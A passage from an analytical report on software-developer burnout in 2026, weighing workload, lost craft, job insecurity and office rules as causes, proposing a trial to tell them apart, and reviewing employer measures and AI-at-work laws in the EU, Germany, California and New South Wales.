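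A developer one standard deviation above average on demands and one below on resources, with an average view of AI, would have a predicted burnout score 0.76 standard deviations above the mean. If her view of AI were one standard deviation more favorable than average, the prediction would fall to 0.51. The intervals for demands and resources overlap in absolute size, so the survey can't show which matters more.

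The three factors together explain about 40% of the differences in burnout between respondents. That is a lot for a survey of this kind, but it leaves 60% to things the model doesn't include, such as health, family and a manager's character.

The measure of demands combined workload with organisational pressure to use AI, and workload contributed more. The weight for pressure had a *p*-value of .064, which means that if pressure added nothing beyond workload, chance would still produce a weight at least this large about 6% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. This is weak evidence that pressure is harmless, because if a manager's enthusiasm for AI leads to more assignments, and the assignments exhaust people, the harm appears under workload in a model that holds workload constant. One respondent said: "the tools are fine, what they've done to leadership expectations is absolutely awful".

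Among resources, autonomy contributed more than time and training to learn AI. Three questions measured autonomy, covering how much influence people had over their tasks and whether they had enough authority for their responsibilities. Only one question measured training, so part of the difference may come from better measurement of autonomy.

Comparing employers of different sizes suggests that pressure from above is not enough on its own to raise burnout. The researchers sorted employers into four sizes, from fewer than 50 employees to 5,000 or more. They found no significant difference in burnout between the smallest and largest employers, although the largest scored about 1.2 points higher on pressure on a five-point scale, 0.4 points lower on autonomy and 0.8 points higher on training. Better training might have offset the pressure, or the people who suffered most might have left.

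### Why the model can't show what causes burnout

The survey's largest flaw is that its measures of workload and burnout overlap. One workload statement was "I often have to do more work than I can do well", and one of the four burnout statements was about whether the workload was manageable. Someone who reports having too much work will naturally score higher on both measures.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The reliability figure that Feng and colleagues report implies an average correlation of about 0.39 among the four burnout answers. Suppose workload correlated at 0.6 with the manageability statement and not at all with the other three. Its correlation with the total burnout score would still be about 0.20, half the reported coefficient for demands, even though workload had no relation to exhaustion or lost interest. The actual overlap may be smaller. Researchers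 could check by leaving the manageability statement out of the burnout score and refitting the model.

Everyone answered the survey only once, so it also can't show what came first. Exhaustion may have raised a developer's demands score and lowered her opinion of AI. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that people who were already burned out, for instance by an approaching deadline, may have adopted AI differently.

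Something outside the model may also have caused both the workload and the burnout. Suppose a company lays off two people from a team of ten and the other eight take over their work. Each now has 25% more to do and worries about more layoffs. A survey of the eight would show heavy workloads and high burnout, and the model would link the two, though the layoffs caused both.

The evidence about AI itself is even less direct. Feng and colleagues conclude that AI adoption heightens burnout by increasing job demands, but their model doesn't measure how much anyone used AI, and the workload statements they quote don't mention AI. Their survey is good evidence that overworked developers with little autonomy feel worse. To attribute the overwork to AI, they would need to compare developers' workloads before and after adoption, or with and without the tools.

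### Whether developers are grieving for their craft

A rival explanation is that developers are losing the part of the job they loved. Someone who enjoyed solving problems in code may now spend the day describing problems to an AI agent and checking its answers. She could work a comfortable 35 hours a week and still come to feel that the work is no longer hers.

Bilić Arar (2026) argues in *Engineers grieve a job that no longer exists* that engineers are resigning over identity, not workload. The article, published in LeadDev for engineering managers, draws on the work of Annie Vella, who studied AI coding assistants for a master's thesis. Vella found that nearly half of engineers worried that prompting AI would become more important than their core skills. She has also spoken to several engineers who question their career choice, and describes a company where a number of engineers resigned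 at once, some of them hoping the role would go back to what it was.

These accounts show that the grief is real for some people, but they don't support the claim that workload isn't the cause, because engineers who approach a researcher known for writing about identity are likely to have identity on their minds. The article also cites the 442-developer survey, in which workload was the largest contributor to the demands score. That survey didn't measure professional identity, so it can't show whether identity matters more or less than workload. One respondent had both complaints, and described moving "mountains of work" with AI while "losing my passion for the work".

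The Danish case study by Alami and colleagues covers a company they call SoftHouse, which has 1,200 employees and makes software for public health, taxation and other regulated fields. SoftHouse introduced GitHub Copilot in January 2025, dropped it after three months because of complaints about code quality, and switched to Claude tools. It didn't require anyone to use AI, and a year later it had not reached its goal of 50% adoption among engineers.

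The interviews, which averaged 50 minutes, revealed five psychological costs:

- anxiety about answering for AI's output
- disruption of people's identity as skilled makers
- loss of meaning and satisfaction
- more mental effort and a heavier workload
- distress about an uncertain future

One participant feared a boring job of reviewing things, "which nobody likes", instead of building them. A senior programme manager with 40 years' experience said, "I did not go to university to do this". Another engineer often codes without AI to keep his skills.

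Craft and workload were hard to separate at SoftHouse because each affected the other. Engineers remained responsible for code they hadn't written, so they checked it line by line, which added to their work. One said the work would be much faster if they weren't responsible for what AI produced. Another said that AI "eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong".

The study can't show how common these problems are. The participants volunteered through the director of the company's AI programme, who was also one of the 21 interviewees. Nineteen had worked in software for at least ten years, so they had built their careers on the skills that AI was taking over. Twelve later commented on a draft of the findings and generally recognised their experience in it, but those who chose to comment may have been more likely to agree with it.

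In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported that when they programmed with AI, they talked to colleagues less, entered deep focus less often and felt less in control of the code. More experienced engineers reported larger differences. The paper leaves open whether these answers come from experience with AI or from preconceptions about it.

Feng and colleagues found no significant link between experience and burnout, and their estimate pointed slightly towards less burnout among experienced developers. If lost craft were the main cause of burnout, experienced developers would probably be more burned out than juniors. But seniority brings autonomy, which might compensate for the lost craft, and experienced developers may badly miss the old job without being exhausted by the new one.

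The symptoms reported in the State of Devs survey fit the craft explanation somewhat better. Lost motivation and cynicism were more common than feeling drained, and only a third of those who answered had trouble disconnecting from work. This is more consistent with people having stopped caring about the job than with being unable to get away from it. But low pay, poor managers or the fear of layoffs can also make people cynical. In the Adaptavist survey, a minority of developers (40%) found their work less enjoyable because of AI.

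Identity may matter more for how people see their careers than for burnout. Lenny's Newsletter found that AI's effect on people's sense of identity predicted their feelings about work better than any other factor measured, but the quality of their manager was a better predictor of burnout.

In the Job Demands-Resources model, conversations with colleagues and control over one's code are resources, so losing the craft of programming should mainly cause cynicism, while excessive work should mainly cause exhaustion. A survey that combines cynicism and exhaustion into one burnout score will miss the best evidence for whether lost craft or excessive work explains the burnout.

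### Layoffs, weak hiring and office rules

Developers could also be anxious because they might lose their jobs. Technology companies had laid off more than 200,000 people in 2026 by early December, according to the tracker Trueup, cited in KQED's *AI Is Making Tech Workers ‘Anxious and Overworked,’ New Report Says* (2026). Nearly one in ten State of Devs respondents had lost a job to layoffs in the previous nine months. Just over a quarter thought it at least somewhat likely that they would have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control.

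Developers who stay employed have few other jobs to move to. Ahn and Carollo's finding that unemployment has risen most in the occupations exposed to AI fits what developers report about hiring. *AI workload rises for 59% in tech, Web Summit survey finds* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an engineer who wrote that "no entry level developers are being hired". When a team hires no juniors, its senior developers have nobody to hand routine work to.

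Online discussion may make the job market seem worse than it is. Comeau (2025), a developer and writer who reviewed the results of a 2025 developer survey, concluded that conditions had worsened, but less than online communities had led him to expect. By late 2026, though, layoffs were large enough to make fear about the job market reasonable.

AI contributes to fear about jobs, even among people who never use it. Tech Equity, an advocacy nonprofit in Oakland, and another group, What We Will, surveyed 373 current and former technology workers. KQED reports that 78% said AI had increased stress at work, and that 76% of those with jobs were concerned about its impact on their job security. The survey was small, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to answer a nonprofit that campaigns on such issues. Respondents also had to judge whether AI was the cause, and a worried employee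 may find it hard to separate the effects of AI from those of high interest rates, a falling share price or a bad manager.

Feng and colleagues can't test whether job insecurity causes burnout, because their burnout score includes job security. They would have to remove it from the score and measure it separately.

Job insecurity can also make a target more harmful. At SoftHouse, staff rated their own AI use on a maturity model, and managers wanted them to reach its upper levels. One test manager found this "very offensive and uncomfortable" because of news reports that such measurements were getting people fired. She believed her colleagues used AI partly out of fear. The same model might have seemed a harmless training exercise at a company where nobody expected layoffs.

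Office-attendance rules are a weaker explanation for developers as a group. In Ensono's survey, 53% of the women said their organisations wanted them in the office on more days than a year earlier, and 49% named caring responsibilities as the biggest difficulty with working in the office. With a 45-minute commute each way, one extra day adds an hour and a half of travel a week, which is as much as some estimates of AI's effect on working hours. For a parent who has to collect a child from school at three, the extra day could matter far more than a new coding tool.

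But only 18% of developers in the Stack Overflow survey go to an office every day. Office rules also aren't new. Ensono's *Speak Up 2025* (2025) found that 82% of women in technology faced return-to-office mandates in 2024, based on a similar sample of 1,500 women surveyed that December. The 82% figure measures how many had a mandate, while the 53% figure measures how many had a stricter one than before, so the two don't show that the pressure has eased. Office rules could explain part of the strain on parents and carers, but they are unlikely to explain a general rise in burnout among developers in 2026.

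Workload is better supported than these other explanations, although survey results conflict on whether AI has increased or reduced it. Constantin reports that 59% of respondents to a survey by Web Summit, a technology conference, said AI had increased their workload. In Ensono's survey, 62% of women said AI made their workloads more manageable, and 42% said they had to produce more in less time when using it. These shares total 104%, so at least 4% of the women reported both.

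### How to separate tools, targets and insecurity

Stack Overflow has promised to publish its full dataset, which could provide an easy first test. Developers who work alone use the same AI tools as employees but have no manager to raise their targets. If heavy AI users were equally unhappy in both groups, the tools or the loss of craft would look like the more likely cause. If only the employees were unhappy, management would. The comparison would be rough, because freelancers choose to work alone, have clients with deadlines and may be even less secure than employees.

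A better trial would give every team the same tools and randomly raise some teams' targets, but it wouldn't test the effect of job insecurity. An employer can't ethically make people fear for their jobs as an experiment, but it can randomly choose some teams and guarantee that nobody on them will lose their job for a year. Each explanation would then predict a different pattern of exhaustion across the teams.

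| Group | If targets are the cause | If insecurity is the cause | If the tools are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old target, job guarantee | No rise | No rise | Rise |
| Old target, no guarantee | No rise | Rise | Rise |
| Higher target, job guarantee | Rise | No rise | Rise |
| Higher target, no guarantee | Rise | Rise | Rise |

If exhaustion rises in all four groups, some other change at the company could be the cause instead of the tools, unless teams got the tools in different months. If targets do harm mainly because people fear dismissal, exhaustion should rise most in the last group, which has both a higher target and no job guarantee, and the rise should be larger than the sum of the two separate effects.

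Such a trial would need about 500 developers to have an 80% chance of detecting that higher targets raise exhaustion by a quarter of a standard deviation, if each developer's answers were independent. But teammates share a manager and a codebase, so their answers tend to be similar. With teams of eight and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' answers, the number rises to about 850. Detecting an extra effect of the same size from combining targets with insecurity would take roughly four times as many, or 3,400. Only a large employer, or several smaller ones together, could run the trial.

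Researchers would have to exclude questions about workload and job security from the exhaustion and cynicism scores, and ask whether developers still find meaning in the work. If developers with guaranteed jobs and unchanged targets were rested but increasingly cynical, that would be good evidence for the craft explanation.

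## What employers and lawmakers can change

Employers can change how they introduce AI without waiting for such a trial, but the right change depends on what causes the strain. A company that thinks the tools cause it would limit their use. One that thinks its targets cause it would change what it measures, and one that expects the strain to pass would pay for training and wait.

### Limits on how people use AI

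In an article reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, Ranganathan and Ye write that asking staff to self-regulate "isn't a winning strategy". They instead recommend an "AI practice" that relies on shared habits.

One habit is a deliberate pause before a major decision, when someone on the team has to give one argument against it and explain how it serves the company's goals. Another is sequencing, in which people save AI results and non-urgent messages for a natural break instead of reacting to each one. The authors also want protected time for colleagues to talk, because work with AI is often solitary and a model offers only one synthesised point of view. Ye told Counts that the aim was not to slow innovation.

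Sequencing has a drawback, however. Suppose a developer's agents finish 24 tasks at random times during an eight-hour day. If she checks each result as it arrives, she is interrupted 24 times. If she checks every two hours, she stops only four times, but the average result waits an hour, and any agent that needs her approval sits idle until then. Sequencing reduces the tiring switches between tasks but not the amount of work, because she still has 24 results to check.

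The Berkeley article describes a company without an AI practice and doesn't test one. The proposal fits what researchers know about recovery, which makes it reasonable to try but doesn't show that it works. Capping the number of agents one person runs would reduce the load more directly. In the brain fry survey, productivity ratings dropped at four AI tools, but this is only weak evidence for a cap, so an employer that allowed three agents per developer would be guessing at the number.

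Pauses are also easy to cancel. A team that is behind on its target will probably work through its protected hour to catch up, so how well pauses work depends partly on the targets.

### Team measures in place of individual scores

DORA advises companies to stop attaching token counts to individual people. Conaway calls company-wide totals meaningless and individual scores harmful, and suggests counting tokens by team, application or type of task. A manager who learns that moving an old database took 300 million tokens can decide whether the next move is worth the money, but attaching that number to an engineer mostly gives the engineer a reason to worry.

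Conaway grants that a leaderboard can get hesitant developers to try AI, and that it identifies heavy users who could teach their colleagues. But DORA has heard of developers hiding their best prompts to stay ahead. A company that wants developers to teach their colleagues could ask for volunteers instead of ranking anyone.

To judge results, DORA recommends its usual measures of software delivery, plus the cost of each accepted change and the share of code that needs rework. Starburst, a data platform company, ignores token totals and looks at delivery and how quickly it resolves incidents. Salesforce has begun counting "Agentic Work Units", which are tasks that AI has completed. This is closer to a result than a token count, but it still measures output, and people could inflate it by splitting one task into several.

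None of these measures shows how hard anyone worked. Conaway also relies on examples and DORA's general research, and does not compare companies before and after they dropped individual scores. The closest evidence to such a comparison is the retail trial by Friebel and colleagues, in which removing a checklist helped only some stores.

Team scores also create pressure. When a team of five falls behind, everyone knows who is slow, and a colleague on parental leave lowers the total unless the company adjusts for the absence.

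### A dashboard that counts review and evening work

An output goal is less likely to overload people if managers see it alongside the work it creates. In a hypothetical team of eight, for example, each developer sets aside four hours a week for code review, and a careful review takes 45 minutes.

| Weekly average for the team | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | 40 | 60 |
| Review hours needed | 30 | 45 |
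| Review hours set aside | 32 | 32 |
| Share of activity outside normal hours | 6% | 10% |

A manager who looked only at the first row would see that the team has raised its output by 50%, and might ask for more. The next two rows show that the team is now 13 hours short of the review time it needs. Reviewers can make up the difference by reading faster, at 32 minutes per pull request, or by working late, which the last row suggests some are doing. If total activity also grew by half, activity outside normal hours rose 2.5-fold.

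The manager can either give each developer about 5.6 hours a week for review and remove some of their other work, or hold output at about 42 pull requests, the most the team can review properly in 32 hours. The company that ordered a doubling had no such limit, and the load per reviewer doubled.

People could game this dashboard too. Developers can submit fewer but larger pull requests, which makes the review hours needed look lower than they are. Someone who works at night can wait until nine in the morning to submit her changes, which improves the last row but leaves her just as tired. A manager can add review hours to the calendar without removing any other work.

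Managers could also use the data in the last row for surveillance. In a team of eight, they could easily guess who was active at 11 p.m. A father who collects his children at three and returns to work at eight would look like a problem, although that schedule may suit him. Worse, a manager might start to admire people for being online at midnight. The company could reduce these risks by publishing only quarterly team averages, deleting individual timestamps and banning their use in reviews. It should also avoid a live display, because Siegel and colleagues found a stronger link between monitoring and stress when the systems gave feedback.

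Asking employees an anonymous question about exhaustion every quarter would be less intrusive than logging their activity. The answers would stop being useful if managers' bonuses depended on them, because managers would then have a reason to coach their teams on how to answer.

### A rule for raising targets

A company can weaken the ratchet effect by announcing in advance when it will raise a target and by how much. For example, it could promise to leave targets unchanged for a year, then raise one only if the team has beaten it for two quarters in a row, with enough review time and no increase in evening work or exhaustion. Each increase would be no more than half the gain.

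The developer in the earlier example now takes 3.7 hours per task, including checking, so she can finish 10.8 tasks in 40 hours instead of 10. Under this rule, her new target is 10.4, which takes her about 38.5 hours. The company gets 4% more work, she gets back about an hour and a half a week, and she has less reason to hide what the tool can do.

The argument for such a rule comes from the theory of the ratchet effect, and the numbers are invented. Developers also have to believe the promise will be kept. A new executive could cancel it by email, but a signed agreement with staff representatives would be harder to cancel. Developers who expect layoffs may still exceed the target to look indispensable.

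### Time to learn and freedom to choose

If the strain comes from learning, the remedies are training and patience. For *The impact of AI on the workplace*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed employers and workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. It found that training and consulting workers were each associated with better outcomes for them. The surveys predate coding agents, and employers that train and consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways, which could explain the association. The survey of 442 developers found similar associations for autonomy and training.

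Training only helps if it replaces other work. A developer who spends four hours of a 40-hour week learning has time for nine of her usual ten four-hour tasks. If her target stays at ten, she has to work four extra hours to meet it. An employer can avoid this example of the productivity pressure paradox by cutting the target by 10% for as long as the learning lasts. That could be a long time, since many of the engineers in Vella and Blincoe's study changed their tools within six months.

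Employers can easily let workers choose when to use AI, and Meta's revised review criteria are a step in that direction. But this choice means little if targets are based on the speed of work done with AI, because a developer who must finish 12.5 tasks a week can't choose to write the code by hand.

Employers can act while the causes of exhaustion are still disputed. They could lower targets for the first six months of a rollout and keep measuring it afterwards. If exhaustion is still high a year later, more training is unlikely to be enough.

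### What the law covers in December 2026

Few laws limit how much work an employer can demand because of AI. Most laws relevant to AI at work deal with data, automated decisions or particular kinds of surveillance.

| Rule | Status | Covers usage metrics? | Covers workload? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | In force | Yes, as personal data | No |
| EU ban on inferring emotions at work | In force | No | No |
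| EU rules on high-risk AI in employment | Adopted, apply later | If AI evaluates staff | No direct limit |
| EU Quality Jobs Act | Pending | Probably | Possibly |
| German works councils' rights | In force | Yes, as monitoring | Partly, through hours |
| California's SB 947 | Signed, applies later | Only for automated discipline or dismissal | No |
| California's SB 7 | Vetoed in 2025 | Would have covered similar decisions | No |
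| New South Wales law on digital work systems | Passed, main duties not in force by June | Yes | Yes, if software allocates the work |

#### The European Union

The labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026) that an employer can follow the GDPR and still impose unreasonable targets. They cite an October survey of small and medium-sized EU companies in which 42% used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses.

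The EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would stop a company from scoring engineers' moods on video calls, but it doesn't cover a leaderboard that ranks them by AI token use.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems are more relevant. They require human oversight and transparency, and the employment category includes promotion, dismissal, task allocation and performance monitoring, according to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Even then, they may not cover a simple program that adds up tokens, because some management software falls outside the Act's definition of AI, as Aloisi and De Stefano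 note.

The Platform Work Directive gives people stronger rights, including human review of significant decisions. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. But it covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026)), so it doesn't help salaried developers.

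The planned Quality Jobs Act could fill some of these gaps. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists excessive monitoring and psychosocial hazards (features of a job that can damage mental health) among the subjects under discussion. EU law currently refers to psychosocial risks only implicitly and sets no requirements to prevent them, according to *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS). An explicit duty to prevent these risks might cover exhausting work targets, whether a manager or a program set them.

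At the end of November, Commission executive vice-president Roxana Mînzatu hoped to adopt the proposal in early December. Adoption would only start the legislative process, since Parliament and national governments would still have to agree on a text. Aloisi and De Stefano want the law to require risk assessments before and during the use of a system, and to require that harmful systems be suspended.

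#### Works councils

German employees have more say than the EU's rules give them. In any workplace with at least five employees, staff can elect a works council, which shares decisions with management on working hours, monitoring and dismissal procedures, as *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* describes. A council could therefore refuse a leaderboard that names individuals, or accept a dashboard on condition that managers never use it in reviews. It has less control over an output target that an executive announces by email, though it can resist the overtime that follows. These rights help only where staff have elected a council.

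An OECD experiment, *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management*, gives some support to consultation. In three German manufacturing firms, workers, managers and works council members discussed a simulated management system and how to change it. They agreed on a design that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs. Aloisi and De Stefano overstate this result when they say that consultation preserved the gains, because the participants judged a simulation and nobody measured the effects of using the system in a firm for a year.

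In heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, Martin Krzywdzinski of the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, concedes that consultation can slow the introduction of new systems but considers the delay a good investment. A few months' delay might also give developers time to learn the tools before the targets change.

#### California

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on AI at work on 30 September 2026. SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information (Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026)). The requirements, which include notices to workers and access to data, start on 1 July 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must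 Pull the Trigger* (2026).

SB 947 would not have protected the engineers Coinbase dismissed, because Armstrong decided to fire them himself. It also leaves employers free to count tokens or double a target. *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes automated decision systems as typically predictive AI that produces scores, classifications or recommendations. A program that ranks engineers for dismissal fits that description much better than a plain token total. The human check could also become a formality, much as code review does when overloaded reviewers approve code without comment.

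The other laws are narrower. SB 951 adds information about AI to the notices employers must give before mass layoffs. AB 1883 restricts surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system, and AB 1331 generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. Keystroke logging of the kind Meta used at employees' desks appears to fall outside both surveillance laws, unless the employer uses it to infer emotions.

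Newsom vetoed SB 7, an earlier version of SB 947, in 2025. According to the National Law Review, he objected to its "overly broad restrictions" and said it failed to address actual misuse directly. He also thought it overlapped with the state's new privacy rules on automated decisions, which cover notice, access to information and opting out (Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*). Those rules took effect in January 2026, but employers have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

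California's AI labor laws are some of the only laws of their kind in the United States. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center says there are "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management.

#### New South Wales

The law that deals most directly with workload is a 2026 amendment to workplace safety legislation in New South Wales, the Australian state where the software company Atlassian has its headquarters. Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws* explains that businesses must consider whether allocating work with a digital system creates excessive or unreasonable workloads, performance metrics or monitoring. "Digital work system" covers any algorithm, AI, automation or online platform, so a company couldn't avoid this duty by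 arguing that its dashboard isn't AI.

Union officials with a safety permit who suspect a breach will also be able to demand help inspecting a system, after giving at least 48 hours' notice (SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*). That could let outsiders see how a company's software assigns and scores work, which journalists have had to piece together from leaks.

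The law requires employers to protect workers only "so far as is reasonably practicable". Its specific duty on workload concerns work that software allocates, so it might not cover an executive's order to double output. The main duties were also not in force in June 2026, when the regulator was still preparing guidelines for the inspections. The duties can start no earlier than a month after the guidelines are published (SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*).

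#### The right to disconnect

A right to disconnect lets employees ignore work messages outside working hours. France has required larger companies to negotiate about it since 2017. Australia introduced a right in 2024 to refuse unreasonable contact after hours, and a similar bill in California stalled in committee that year. The EU has no general right to disconnect. The Commission has held a separate consultation with unions and employers about one, and the results will feed into the Quality Jobs Act (Angene (2026), in *The EU Quality Jobs Act*).

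Such rights help a developer whose manager messages her at 9 p.m., but they do little for one who sends an agent a last prompt then, because nobody has contacted her. They also don't help much when a developer can only meet her target by working evenings. An employer could go further and stop agents from delivering results to her overnight, which would combine disconnection with the sequencing that Ranganathan and Ye recommend.

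#### Employers' objections

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The German employers' confederation BDA argues in its *Stellungnahme zum geplanten Gesetzespaket der Europäischen Kommission zum „Quality Jobs Act“* (2026) that good jobs come from competitive companies, not new regulation. It says European firms already face rising costs and complex rules, and that the EU should promote AI instead of hindering it.

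The objection about costs is more convincing for some rules than others. A small firm that had to assess the risks of every scheduling spreadsheet would waste a lot of time. Asking a manager to check the facts before dismissing someone should cost very little, and careful employers already do it. Penalties are a greater worry where the law is vague, and the New South Wales law uses words such as "excessive" and "unreasonable" that leave plenty for courts to decide.

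BDA also wants agreements between employers and unions to take priority over new EU regulation, because such agreements can fit a particular workplace. This argument is strong for workload, because no legislature can know how long a careful code review takes at a given company, while the people who do the reviews can negotiate a minimum number of hours for them. But these workers need someone to negotiate on their behalf, and few software developers in the United States belong to a union.
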